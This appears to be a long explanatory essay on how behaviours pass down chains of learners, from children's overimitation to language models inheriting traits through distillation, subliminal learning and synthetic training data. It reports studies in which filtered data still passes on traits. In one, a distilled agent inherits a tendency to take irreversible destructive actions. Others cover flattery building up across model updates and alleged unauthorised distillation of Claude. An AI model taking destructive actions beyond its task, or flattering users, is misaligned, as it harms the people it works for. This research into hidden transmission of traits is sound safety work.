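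It seems likely that all of these motives are real and that their importance depends on age and task. Mistaken belief is the most plausible motive when young children copy steps on unfamiliar mechanisms, and social motives are most plausible when older children use objects they understand. The motive affects how long a useless practice lasts. People who misunderstand the mechanism will probably stop once they see a shorter method work, but people who think a step is proper, or who do it to please somebody, may continue long after everyone knows it does nothing.

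### Who copies less

Frick, Clément and Gruber (2017), in *Evidence for a sex effect during overimitation*, found that about 60% of published overimitation studies had used Horner and Whiten's box design. In that design, the demonstrator uses the same rod for the useless step and the useful one, which might draw attention to both.

Frick and colleagues tried a different task with 208 children aged 5 to 12 in a French city and in rural Serbia. The children had to lift a small bucket out of a tall jar, and most of them failed at first. An adult then showed some of these children how to bend a pipe cleaner into a hook, after circling the jar with a piece of string for no reason. Only about a third of them copied the string, and the difference in living standards between the two places did not seem to matter. Boys copied it more than girls, although Schleihauf and Hoehl found no difference between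 the sexes in their experiment. Having just struggled with the jar may have helped the children see that the hook was what they had been missing.

Researchers have also observed overimitation in Kalahari Bushman and Aboriginal Australian children, but it does not appear at the same age everywhere. Frick and colleagues cite a study in the Congo Basin, where Richard Berl and Barry Hewlett found it in children without formal schooling only from the age of seven. Perhaps school teaches children to copy whatever an adult shows them, but a difference between communities could have many other causes.

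Small cues can also stop people from copying useless steps. Horner and Whiten mention an experiment in which the demonstrator said "Oops" after a useless action, and three-year-olds left that action out. Marsh and colleagues cite a study in which participants with autism did not copy visibly unnecessary steps on simple objects, but in two other studies children with autism did copy inefficient ways of using tools.

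### What happens as a practice passes down a chain

Copying a step once does not make it a tradition. Nielsen, Cucchiaro and Mohamedally (2012), in *When the Transmission of Culture Is Child's Play*, followed useless steps down chains of three preschool children in Brisbane and Colombo. An adult performed six useless actions and then opened a box. The first child could then show a second, who could show a third. The researchers gave one point for each useless action and one for opening the box.

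When the adult demonstrated in a businesslike way, the first children averaged 6.0 points out of 7, the second children 3.3 and the third children 1.5. In chains where no adult gave a demonstration, children averaged 0.9, all of it for opening the box, so the useless actions had almost vanished by the third child. When the adult demonstrated playfully, with a toy car or a toy cow, the averages were 6.8, 5.0 and 4.2. The toys themselves might have encouraged the actions, although children who received a toy without a demonstration did not invent any of them.

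Nielsen and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment with chains of eight children. Every child kept the useless step when the box was opaque. When it was clear, the five-year-olds had dropped the step by the second child, but the three-year-olds kept passing it along. The step lasted longest among children who could not tell it was useless, either because the box hid the mechanism or because they were too young.

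In 2007, Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish studied iterated learning, in which each person learns from the behaviour of someone who learned in the same way. In their model, every learner starts with the same prior, meaning how likely each possible practice seems before any evidence. After watching the teacher, the learner updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, then adopts a practice at random according to the updated probabilities. Griffiths and Kalish showed that the probability of a learner adopting each practice eventually settles at its prior probability, whatever the first teacher did.

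Suppose that cooks can stir a pot clockwise (A) or anticlockwise (B), and the direction has no effect on the food. Every learner starts out thinking that A is 70% likely to be the right way and B 30%. A learner sees the teacher stir once, and any cook stirs in their own preferred direction 90% of the time. A learner who sees clockwise stirring gives A the probability

$$P(A \mid \text{clockwise}) = \frac{0.7 \times 0.9}{0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.1} \approx 0.95$$

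The same calculation gives A a probability of about 0.21 for a learner who sees anticlockwise stirring. If the teacher follows A, the learner sees clockwise stirring nine times in ten, so the chance of adopting A is

$$0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.21 \approx 0.88$$

If the teacher follows B, the chance of the learner adopting A is about 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.21, or 0.28. These two numbers determine the whole future of the chain. In the long run, the share of cooks who follow A must stay the same from one generation to the next, so it must satisfy

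$$s = 0.88\,s + 0.28\,(1 - s)$$

which gives a share of 0.70, exactly the prior. The table shows how quickly the first teacher's influence fades.

| Position in the chain | Chance of A if the first teacher followed A | Chance of A if the first teacher followed B |
|---|---|---|
| 1st learner | 0.88 | 0.28 |
| 2nd learner | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| 3rd learner | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| 5th learner | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| 10th learner | 0.70 | 0.70 |

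This is not a coincidence of the numbers. If teachers hold practices in proportion to the prior, then the behaviour that learners see is exactly what they would expect to see on average. Updating on it moves some learners towards A and others towards B, and the movements cancel out. In symbols, with h for the teacher's practice, d for what the learner sees and h′ for the practice the learner adopts,

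$$\sum_h p(h)\sum_d p(d \mid h)\,p(h' \mid d) = \sum_d p(d)\,p(h' \mid d) = p(h')$$

The process is slower when learners see more. If each learner watches the teacher stir three times, the chance of passing from B to A falls from 0.28 to about 0.08, and a practice that started with the first teacher lasts much longer. The long-run share of A, however, is still 0.70.

The result depends on how learners choose. If they always adopted the more likely practice instead of choosing at random, everyone in this example would adopt the practice they saw, and the long-run share of A would be 0.50. With a prior of 0.95 for A, they would adopt A regardless of what they saw, and B would disappear after one generation. In both cases, the shares depend only on the learners' expectations and on how clearly they can see what the teacher does.

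Now suppose that stirring anticlockwise prevented the food from burning, but nobody knew. Seven cooks in ten would still stir clockwise, because learners copy the stirring without comparing the food. Survival alone is therefore no evidence that a practice has a function. It becomes evidence only if results influence what people copy, for example if they prefer to learn from cooks whose food never burns. The question of whether results influence copying also arises when a developer repeatedly fine-tunes a model on its own outputs.

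### When pointless rules are useful

A rule that achieves nothing directly can still be useful to a group. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) calls a rule "silly" if following it brings no material benefit to anyone else. Its example is the Awá, a people of Brazil whose men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. The men use only dark feathers, smoke every part of the arrow and carry far more arrows than they need. Anthropologists counted 402 arrows carried on nine foraging trips, and the men used only nine of those arrows. When one man made very long arrows with bright feathers, the others mocked him. The rules mean a great deal to the Awá, who associate bright feathers with spirits and ancestors.

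Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that rules like these show people whether their neighbours will enforce the rules that matter. In each encounter in their simulations, two group members, a potential victim and a bystander, meet a third person who is tempted to break a rule. Some group members always punish violations and others never do, and the third person obeys only if the bystander is a punisher. The victim gains 1 point if the third person obeys an important rule and loses 1 point if they break it, but a silly rule doesn't affect the victim's score either way. Before each encounter, the punishers give up a small part of their score to signal to everyone that they are punishers.

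Ignoring that cost, staying in the group is worthwhile only if more than half of its members are punishers. Nobody knows the true share, so members estimate it from the bystanders they meet, and leave for good if the group no longer seems worth staying in. With only important rules, members risk losing a point each time they learn about a bystander. Silly rules add encounters in which members learn about bystanders with nothing at stake. If nine rules in ten are silly, a member sees about ten bystanders for every encounter that matters.

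This information is valuable only to people who are unsure. A member whose experience is equivalent to having seen 30 punishers and 20 non-punishers estimates that 60% of members are punishers, and meeting one more non-punisher barely changes that estimate. In groups of such confident members, silly rules only took points away. When signalling took 0.02 points from a punisher each time, the groups with the most silly rules soon collapsed, because their punishers lost that small amount far more often.

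The researchers then weakened the members' confidence, as a crisis or an influx of strangers might. Members still started by estimating that 60% of the group were punishers, but this estimate now rested on the equivalent of only two sightings, so meeting a single non-punisher would cut it to 40%. When signalling was only a small burden, about 75% of the groups in which nine rules in ten were silly survived for the whole period shown, and they kept about half of their 100 members on average. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members before they stabilised. When the true share of punishers was only 40%, so members were better off leaving, groups with many silly rules broke up sooner.

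The benefit therefore requires signals that take little effort and real doubt about enforcement. It also requires that people who punish breaches of the dress code will punish theft as well, an assumption that may often be wrong. If villagers enforced rules about feathers but ignored theft, the silly rules would mislead everyone. The simulations show that silly rules could have this function, but the researchers did not test whether they do among the Awá or any other real group.

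If silly rules do serve a function, they serve it as a collection. A group that drops one of its fifty silly rules loses almost no information, and could replace it with any other rule that people see each other enforce. Someone who tested the rules one at a time might conclude that each was useless, and then do considerable harm by abolishing them all.

People enforce a silly rule but not a habit, and a newcomer has to tell the two apart. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, gave this problem to language models. A small model joined two others that were discussing difficult exam questions, and they shared their reasoning with it only if its messages followed a hidden rule, such as including a certain symbol. In one version, the established models also had habits that nobody enforced, such as using the made-up word "velmish". The newcomer copied these habits along with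 the rule, and in set-ups where it followed the rule better, it also copied more of the habits. Penalties for unnecessary copying did not stop it, but the newcomer did less of it when its instructions drew its attention to which messages the others had rejected.

Wynn and colleagues contrast this with human children, who in their view copy useless steps because they infer a social rule. This overstates the difference. The social rule is only one of several explanations, and children kept copying even after Lyons and colleagues warned them. The newcomer model also picked up "velmish" from messages it had just read, without further training.

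## How a later model takes on an earlier assistant's behaviour

The newcomer model copied "velmish" from messages it had just read, so it would presumably lose the word when the conversation ended. Training has a more lasting effect because it changes the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine what it writes. An earlier assistant can influence that training through distillation, the reuse of a company's own model outputs, grading, and the public web.

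### Routes from one assistant to the next

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls this routine, since leading developers distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. It also accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission through more than 16 million exchanges on about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, and says the company switched nearly half its requests to a new Anthropic model within a day of its release. Just Security reports that OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a committee of the US House of Representatives. These are accusations by competitors, and the number of exchanges doesn't show how many were used for training.

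The accused companies wanted skills such as coding and tool use, but in some requests DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer. A student model trained on such text would also learn how Claude explains a solution.

Developers also reuse their own models' outputs to train the next generation. Anthropic (2026) lists "synthetic data generated by other models" among the training data for its autumn 2026 models, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Opus 5.5. The training summary for the slightly older Opus 5 lists data from Anthropic employees' use of internal versions of its models.

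A new model can also start from an older model's weights instead of learning from text the older model wrote. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra is not a fine-tuned version of a prior model. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) says the same of Gemini 3 Pro, but adds that each later model in its family builds on it. Old habits could therefore reach GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3 Pro only through the training data and the graders, but later models in the Gemini 3 Pro family could also inherit them through the weights.

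A grader, like the model that scored Olmo 3's chat answers, can also pass on its preferences. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against written criteria and used the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning. If a grader gave slightly higher scores to answers that restate the request, training would teach the new model to restate requests, even if the grader never did so itself.

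In a related method, the student writes text and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used this method in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* to pass on a teacher's fondness for an animal. The students were continuing ordinary documents, and the researchers had screened out text that mentioned the animal.

The public web is the hardest route for developers to control. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates, from a sample of more than 5 million pages, that hardly any pages before 2022 contained AI-written text, but almost a quarter did by August 2026. Such text is less common on government and university sites, and most common on pages poorly connected to the rest of the web, so a developer who favours well-connected pages would collect less of it. The estimate depends on AI detectors, which make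 mistakes, although it is corrected for the detectors' error rates.

People also write about assistants online. Forethought suggests that a model could learn from this writing how "Claude" or "ChatGPT" behaves and act the same way. The evidence for this is indirect. In some experiments, models trained on text about misbehaving AIs behaved worse, but later training removed most of the effect.

European rules should eventually make these routes easier to compare. According to Mondaq's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*, developers must disclose whether they used AI-generated data and identify the models that produced it. So far, Anthropic's summary for Opus 5 lists only the types of model used, such as "large language models", and gives no amounts, so it doesn't show which route matters most.

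### Learning a preference from lists of numbers

A student model picks up a visible habit, such as restating requests, because it learns to reproduce the teacher's answers. A student can sometimes also learn a trait that its training data never displays. Alex Cloud and colleagues named this subliminal learning and describe it in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, published in *Nature*. Their finding counts against an objection Forethought considers, that there is no reason for an old model's values to carry over when developers select its outputs because they solve problems.

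Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the main experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba. They told one copy of the model that it loved a certain animal and asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They threw out every answer that contained anything except numbers and separators. They then trained a second copy on 10,000 of the remaining lists, without the instruction about the animal, and asked it questions such as "What is your favorite animal?" When the animal was a wolf, the share of answers mentioning wolves rose from 8.9% before training to 50.4% in the most successful version of this set-up.

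Cloud and colleagues also found the effect when the teacher wrote code or solutions to maths problems, and when the trait was broadly harmful behaviour instead of a favourite animal. In their experiments it occurred only if the teacher and student had the same base model, or base models that behaved alike.

They also proved a theorem that helps to explain why the starting point matters. Suppose that the teacher and student begin with the same weights, θ₀, and the teacher takes one small training step towards loving owls. If $L_T$ measures how far a model is from that goal, the teacher's weights change by

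$$\Delta_T = -\varepsilon\,\nabla L_T(\theta_0)$$

where ε is a small positive number. This step also slightly changes the teacher's answers to other questions, including requests for numbers. The student then takes a small step to bring its number answers closer to the teacher's. In the simplest case, where training reduces the squared difference between the two models' answers, the student's weights change by approximately

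$$\Delta_S = \eta\, J^{\top} J\, \Delta_T$$

Here J records how much each weight affects each number answer, and η is another small positive number. The dot product of the two changes shows whether the models moved in similar directions:

$$\Delta_S \cdot \Delta_T = \eta\,\lVert J \Delta_T \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

A squared length is never negative, so the student cannot move in the opposite direction to the teacher. If the product is positive, the student's step also reduces $L_T$, and the student moves towards loving owls even though its training data contained only numbers.

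A toy model with two weights, a and b, shows how this happens. Its answer to the number question is a, and its preference for owls is a + b. To strengthen the teacher's preference for owls, the developer raises both weights by 0.1, which also raises the teacher's number answer by 0.1. If a student closes half the gap in the number answer, its a rises by 0.05, and so does its preference for owls. In a different model whose preference for owls is b − a, copying the same change in the number answer would weaken that preference.

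The theorem guarantees only the direction of a small step, not that the student will move far enough for anyone to notice. It also assumes that the teacher acquired its trait through training, whereas Nief and colleagues gave their teacher an instruction and left its weights unchanged.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation that covers teachers with instructions. A steering vector is a fixed pattern that researchers add to a model's internal activity to push its behaviour in one direction. The instruction to love cats acted much like such a vector, and the student learned a similar one from the numbers. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote, almost none of the preference reached the student. They could also predict which traits would pass on. For four animals, including raccoons and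 frogs, adding the vector did not change the original model's preference, and none of those preferences reached a student.

The student appears to learn largely from arbitrary quirks that it shares with the teacher, rather than from hidden meaning in the numbers, such as extra nines from a teacher that associates cats with nine lives. Hadley and Gultepe (2026) tested this in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* by adding random noise to a model's weights and using the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. If the effect depended on meaningful associations, the noise should have blurred them and weakened it. Instead, the effect became 1.9 times as strong in one model and 1.3 times as strong in another.

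### How closely the two models must match

If arbitrary quirks carry the trait, a teacher should pass on much less of it to a student with different quirks. Tang and colleagues tested this with versions of Pythia, a family of small base models whose developers had varied the random starting weights and the order of the training documents. They compared each student with control students trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference.

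| What the Pythia teacher and student shared | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not document order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Document order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Even in the last row, far more students beat every control than expected by chance. Preferences also passed between the Pythia and OLMo model families, with a median gain of 2.5 points among the 14% of students that beat every control. Matching models are therefore not strictly necessary, contrary to what Cloud and colleagues' results had suggested, but the effect is usually very small without them.

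Some of the signal in Pythia came from how often the teacher wrote each number. Tang and colleagues counted these frequencies, then built new lists by drawing numbers at random with the same frequencies. Students trained on these lists still acquired 40% to 92% of the preference. In OLMo, students acquired only 5% to 36%, so the rest must depend on how the teacher arranged its numbers or responded to particular requests.

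The effect can also be fragile. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on instead of all the model's weights. The effect was strongest with a medium-sized add-on and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the wording of the model's standing instructions. A student trained with the default "You are Qwen" instruction mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers with that instruction and 12.9% without it. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a by-product of LoRA. Tang and colleagues dispute this because they passed on a preference while training all of Pythia's weights. Their model has only 160 million weights, so the result weakens the claim but doesn't show how common the effect is in large models.

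The risk of hidden inheritance is probably greatest when a company distils a model into another with the same starting weights. A competitor that trains an unrelated model on Claude's answers would mostly pick up what is visible in the text. There may be exceptions. Tang and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which preferences passed between different families of models through ordinary prose, despite filtering. Forethought proposes that this might happen because training a model on an earlier assistant's answers teaches it to be the kind of character who would write them, and that character may have other traits.

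### Why filters miss some traits

A developer who wants to block a trait may not know what to look for, because the student may not end up with exactly the teacher's trait. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave teachers 30 traits in each of several categories, such as colours, animals and cities. They measured how much more likely the student became to name each of the 30. A teacher that favoured emerald could make its student favour green more than emerald. In 678 of 900 comparisons (75.3%), some other trait gained more than the teacher's own.

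The teacher's own trait still ranked first about a quarter of the time, compared with one time in 30 under random ranking. The gains were also concentrated among related traits. Early in training, students shifted towards a group of similar traits, and they became more specific later. An odd preference in a new model may therefore be similar to one the old model had, but not identical.

Blocking one visible sign of a trait can cause another to appear. Kim and Choi (2026), in *A balloon effect*, told a teacher model that it loved slugs and asked it for numbers. It wrote 8 as the second digit slightly too often. When the researchers banned that, it wrote 3 too often as the third digit, and when they banned that too, it wrote 8 there instead. Across 192 combinations of model, trait and output format, a ban produced a new excess in 102, while teachers with neutral instructions never showed one.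 In a stricter test, the researchers banned all digits, and a snail-loving teacher wrote the word "Snail" in place of numbers. When they banned the name, it wrote "snai", and when they banned the letters "sna", it wrote "snill" and "snoo".

The teachers' numbers had some meaning, since teachers that loved larger and faster animals produced higher numbers. But when Kim and Choi equalised the average size of two teachers' numbers, the students learned just as much, which fits Hadley and Gultepe's view that most of the useful signal is arbitrary.

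Bans work better than the balloon comparison suggests. The widest ban that Kim and Choi tested left most of the difference between a raven teacher's output and a snail teacher's output, yet it cut what students learned to a quarter. Altering the part of the model that encoded the trait in the numbers cut it only to a half. Bans also worked better on teachers that had acquired their preference through fine-tuning. In these teachers, the preference was a push towards the first letters of the animal's name, so banning those letters stopped students from picking it up. An inherited convention also comes from training, so it may be easier to block than an instruction, but fine-tuning a model to name a favourite animal is much narrower than the training that shapes an assistant.

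Filters also failed in experiments on agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, trained a teacher on 150 tasks where deleting something was the right answer. They then had it plan 400 harmless tasks, such as reading files and writing reports, and discarded every record that named a destructive tool or contained any of 25 kinds of word, including "remove", "clean" and "drop". A student trained on the remaining records was then given ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, where it could choose a destructive or a reversible action. It chose the destructive action first in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the original model.

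The result varied from 8.8% to 59.8% between training runs. Some of the increase may not come from the teacher's tendency to delete. The researchers trained another teacher on the same tasks, with reversible actions in place of destructive ones, and found that distillation alone made students somewhat more destructive. When agents could investigate before acting, this general effect disappeared, but the effect of the first teacher's tendency to delete remained. In that more realistic test, the student permanently destroyed something in 33.9% of its attempts, compared with 6.4% for the original model.

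The filter may have made the problem worse. In one run it removed 336 of the teacher's 400 records, but at most three from a control teacher. The records left after such filtering are an unusual sample, which an auditor can't see by checking them one by one. Clean-looking data is weak evidence of what the next model will learn, whether a developer wants to preserve a useful habit or keep out an unwanted one.

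### Whether a trait grows over generations

If each model learns from the last, a small quirk might grow until it dominates. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested this by training chains of models, each on its predecessor's outputs. ("Idempotent" means that repeating an operation changes nothing further.) They introduced seven traits into the first models: mystical bliss, superstitious optimism about luck, flattery of the user, hopelessness, contempt for humanity, generally harmful behaviour and pessimism about the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia. Another model scored each trait from 1 to 100. The researchers counted a trait as amplified if, in the fourth round or later, it scored at least 15 points higher than in the first trained model.

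The experiments used three kinds of training, including supervised fine-tuning and document training. In supervised fine-tuning, each new model learned from its predecessor's answers to people asking for advice. In document training, base models learned from free-form documents, which roughly imitates how AI text on the web reaches a new model. Every round of these two methods started from the original model, so the trait could pass on only through the text.

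Traits usually stayed about the same or faded. With enough examples, some lasted for 20 rounds without growing. Document training amplified a trait in only 12 of 270 trials, which covered three of the seven traits. Supervised fine-tuning amplified traits in a few cases, but very small changes could stop the growth. Belief in luck grew when the first model learned from 24 examples, but with 26 it had nearly vanished by the sixth round. When the researchers repeated the 24-example case ten times from the same first model, with different random choices afterwards, the trait never grew. Growth also damaged the models, and one ended up answering almost entirely in emojis.

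The third kind was preference training, which uses pairs of answers and which Olmo 3 also went through. The favoured answer came from the latest model and the rejected one from the original model. When each round continued from the previous round's weights, traits grew reliably across a wide range of settings, and the models often remained coherent, although their sentences became shorter. When each round restarted from the original weights, this growth mostly disappeared. The one exception needed a large amount of data and a constant step size, and even then the growth stopped after the second round.

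The difference makes sense if copying is slightly imperfect. Suppose each new model in a chain learns 90% of its predecessor's tendency to restate requests. After n rounds the tendency is

$$s_n = 0.9^n s_0$$

which leaves about 35% after ten rounds. Perfect copying would keep it constant, but neither kind of copying makes it grow. Preference training that continues from the old weights sets a moving target instead. Each round pushes the model further from the original and towards its latest version, so even small pushes add up. Restarting throws away the previous pushes, and the original model's own tendencies pull each new copy back, much as the learners' expectations do in chains of people.

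This is mostly reassuring about bad habits, which a developer can study for a while without expecting them to grow rapidly. It is less reassuring about useful habits, because one that nobody knows about could fade over several generations without anyone deciding to remove it. Large datasets make this less likely, since traits in these experiments held up better when each round used 250 or 1,000 examples instead of a few dozen, and commercial developers use far more than that. But those developers also mix in text from people and other models, which may dilute the habit.

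A trait could more plausibly grow within a family of models that a company keeps updating. If users consistently prefer flattering answers and the company trains each update on those preferences, flattery could build up from one update to the next. Roe and colleagues suggest restarting each round of training from the original weights, which would limit this buildup. Their models and datasets were small, so the exact point at which a trait grows or fades will probably differ in commercial training.

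### What coding agents copy from their teachers

In nearly all these experiments, researchers planted a trait and then looked for it. They chose traits such as loving wolves because these are easy to name and count. Such experiments show convincingly that traits pass on, but researchers can't search by name for a useful convention that nobody has noticed. A favourite animal also has no useful function, so these experiments can't show whether a student model inherits a trait's function along with the trait.

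*Agent trajectories as programs* (Oderinwale, 2026) comes closer, because nobody planted the habits it measured. It compared how ten coding agents went about fixing bugs in real software, breaking their work into steps such as searching the code, reading a file, editing it and running a test. One of the agents, SWE-agent-LM-32B, is a Qwen model that its developers fine-tuned on the recorded work of another, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

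She measured the difference between two agents by how often they used each kind of step. If p and q are the two agents' step frequencies, and H measures how varied a set of frequencies is, the difference is

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p,q) = H\!\left(\frac{p+q}{2}\right) - \frac{H(p)+H(q)}{2}$$

This measure of difference is 0 if two agents use each kind of step as often as each other, and 1 if they have no kinds of step in common. It was 0.25 between the student and its teacher. It was about 0.52 between models from different generations of the same family, and about 0.53 even for the same model running in different control software. The student used all the kinds of step that its teacher did, but relied more heavily on some of them.

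The two agents were both unusually likely, compared with the other agents, to create a new file and then immediately run a test. The student's developers wanted it to fix bugs and presumably did not specify this sequence, so it looks like an inherited convention. However, the comparison does not include the Qwen model before fine-tuning, so some of the resemblance might have been there from the start. The evidence also comes from only one pair of models.

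If the teacher's procedures were useful, the student might succeed more often when it followed them closely, but the evidence for this is very thin. The student's successful attempts shared 0.204 of the teacher's patterns of tool use, and its failed attempts shared 0.193. Oderinwale takes this as a sign that imitating the teacher's procedure could help, but the gap is tiny, and easy bugs may be a simpler explanation. An easy bug may lead both agents through the same few obvious steps, and the student would probably fix it whether or not it had copied anything. To find out whether creating a file and running a test helps, someone would have to stop the student from doing it and see whether it fixed fewer bugs.

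## Finding an inherited behaviour and tracing its source

Developers usually compare a new assistant with the previous one to find out what has changed. This reveals habits that appeared or grew between the two versions, but it hides the ones they share. If both assistants restate 60% of requests, the comparison shows no change, and restating looks like a normal part of how assistants answer. To find inherited habits, the developer needs to compare the new assistant with something that did not learn from the assistant's predecessors.

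### Choosing what to compare the assistant with

Human writing is the obvious text to compare the assistant's with. If human support staff rarely restated requests, the assistant probably did not get the habit from them. But recent web text is a poor sample of human writing. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* estimates that the share of pages containing AI text has grown by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025, and that by August 2026 it had reached 11.6% even in the best-connected group of sites, which includes the Internet Archive. A developer who used this year's pages would partly be comparing the assistant with earlier AI models, from which it may have inherited the habit.

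Pages from before late 2022 avoid that problem, but they differ from an assistant's answers in other ways. An assistant may restate requests more often than a news article simply because news articles don't answer requests. Old support chats or tutoring transcripts would make a fairer comparison.

Comparing a model with one from another lineage (a separate family of models) can show which habits are peculiar to one company. But if both companies trained on ChatGPT's answers, both models may restate requests, and the comparison won't reveal the habit. *TokenPrint* (2026) describes a way to map how closely models' outputs resemble each other, using only 250 runs of each model. The map suggests which models might be related, and so which to avoid as a comparison, but it can't prove that one learned from another.

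Oderinwale found that coding agents released around the same time tended to behave alike. Companies working at the same time probably collect many of the same web pages and aim for the same benchmarks, so their models may share habits without having learned them from each other.

Base models from before late 2022 cannot have learned from ChatGPT. But they are usually weaker than current models, and they weren't trained on the hidden markers that separate a user's turn from the assistant's. *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) traced how two families of open models came to describe themselves. The chat versions of one model, OLMo 2, called themselves an AI in 31% to 34% of answers with the markers, but in only 5% to 7% without them. A developer who tests a chat model with the markers and a base model without them could easily mistake an effect of the format for an effect of training.

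An earlier version of the same model can be a good comparison after all, as long as it dates from before the suspected text entered the training data. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, tried to work out which of four possible teachers a student model had learned from. At first they checked which teacher's answers the student found most predictable. This picked the right teacher for only 2 of 19 students, because some teachers write text that any model finds easy to predict. They then took into account how predictable the same answers were to an earlier version of the student:

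$$\text{score} = \ell_R(y) - \ell_S(y)$$

Here y is a teacher's answer, and ℓ is its average surprisal per token under the earlier version R or the student S, with lower values meaning the answer is more predictable. Suppose that training reduced the surprisal of teacher A's answers from 1.5 to 1.0, and of teacher B's from 0.9 to 0.8. The larger drop suggests that A is the teacher, although the student's surprisal alone would favour B. With this correction for the earlier version, Rawat and colleagues identified the right teacher for all 19 students.

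The earlier version has to be similar enough to the student. For one teacher, accuracy fell from 100% to zero when the researchers replaced an earlier version trained to follow instructions with one that wasn't. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models have no suitable related model, so Rawat and colleagues used the far older GPT-2 XL, and they consider the result highly uncertain.

The method can also identify the wrong teacher. When the researchers left the true teacher off the list and also set the detection threshold without it, they got a false match for 5 of the 19 students. Even a correct match shows only that the student learned from a certain teacher, not which of the student's habits came from that teacher.

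### The goblin investigation

OpenAI's search for the source of its models' goblin metaphors began in November 2025, when users complained after the launch of GPT-5.1 that the model was oddly overfamiliar. Staff started checking for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked them to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. This comparison with the previous model worked only because the habit was growing and somebody already had a word to look for.

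The numbers did not seem alarming at the time. After GPT-5.4 brought a bigger increase, staff looked at where the goblins appeared. Many were in answers to users who had chosen "Nerdy", an optional playful personality. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Compared with all other responses, the number of mentions per response was higher by a factor of

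$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5} \approx 78$$

OpenAI reasoned that a general internet trend would have spread more evenly, which is a fair argument against human text as the source. But the standing instruction for this personality was to use language playfully, and that alone might have produced the concentration.

Staff then used Codex, the company's coding agent, to examine answers from reinforcement learning. For each task, they compared the scores of answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with the scores of answers that did not. The reward signal for the Nerdy personality tended to give higher scores to the answers with creatures in 76.2% of the datasets. Because the answers compared were to the same task, the difference can't be explained by some tasks being about fantasy stories. But the answers with creatures may also have been more playful in other ways, which could explain their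 higher scores. Rescoring the same answer with only the word changed would have settled this, but OpenAI reports no such test and does not say how large the score differences were.

This explained the goblins in Nerdy answers but not the ones elsewhere, because the reward applied only when the Nerdy instruction was present. Staff therefore tracked how often the words appeared with and without the instruction as training progressed. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. For example, if they tripled with the instruction, they also roughly tripled without it, from a much lower level. This suggests that rewarding the personality changed how the model wrote in general. But some other change in training could have raised both rates, and OpenAI does not report a training run without the Nerdy reward.

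The first evidence that one model had inherited the habit from another came from GPT-5.5, which launched without the Nerdy personality but mentioned goblins even more than GPT-5.4. Staff searched its fine-tuning data and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". They also identified mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

The earlier steps only suggested that the habit could be passed on. The search of the fine-tuning data established inheritance, because it showed that GPT-5.5 had learned from examples containing the habit. OpenAI describes how its models' own answers get into such data. It is still unclear how much of GPT-5.5's habit was inherited. Its training began before staff had identified the faulty reward, so the same reward could have produced some of the goblins afresh. OpenAI reports no function for the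 goblins and does not describe looking for one.

### Refusals in base models

"Goblin" is a rare word, so a sudden increase is easy to spot. Refusals are much harder to trace because people refuse requests all the time.

Base models refuse some harmful requests, although researchers commonly assumed that models learn to do this only during fine-tuning. In 2024, a team gave 100 harmful requests to three base models and counted answers as refusals if they opened with phrases such as "I cannot" or "As an AI". The base models refused 48% of the requests on average, compared with 90% for the chat models built from them. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* later revisited this result in Llama 3.1.

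Two of the three base models, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 and Google's Gemma 2, came out after ChatGPT, so they might have learned to refuse from chatbot answers on the web. The third, Meta's LLaMA 1, served as a control because the web pages it was trained on dated from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. It also refused about half of the requests, so a base model can learn to refuse without training on ChatGPT's answers.

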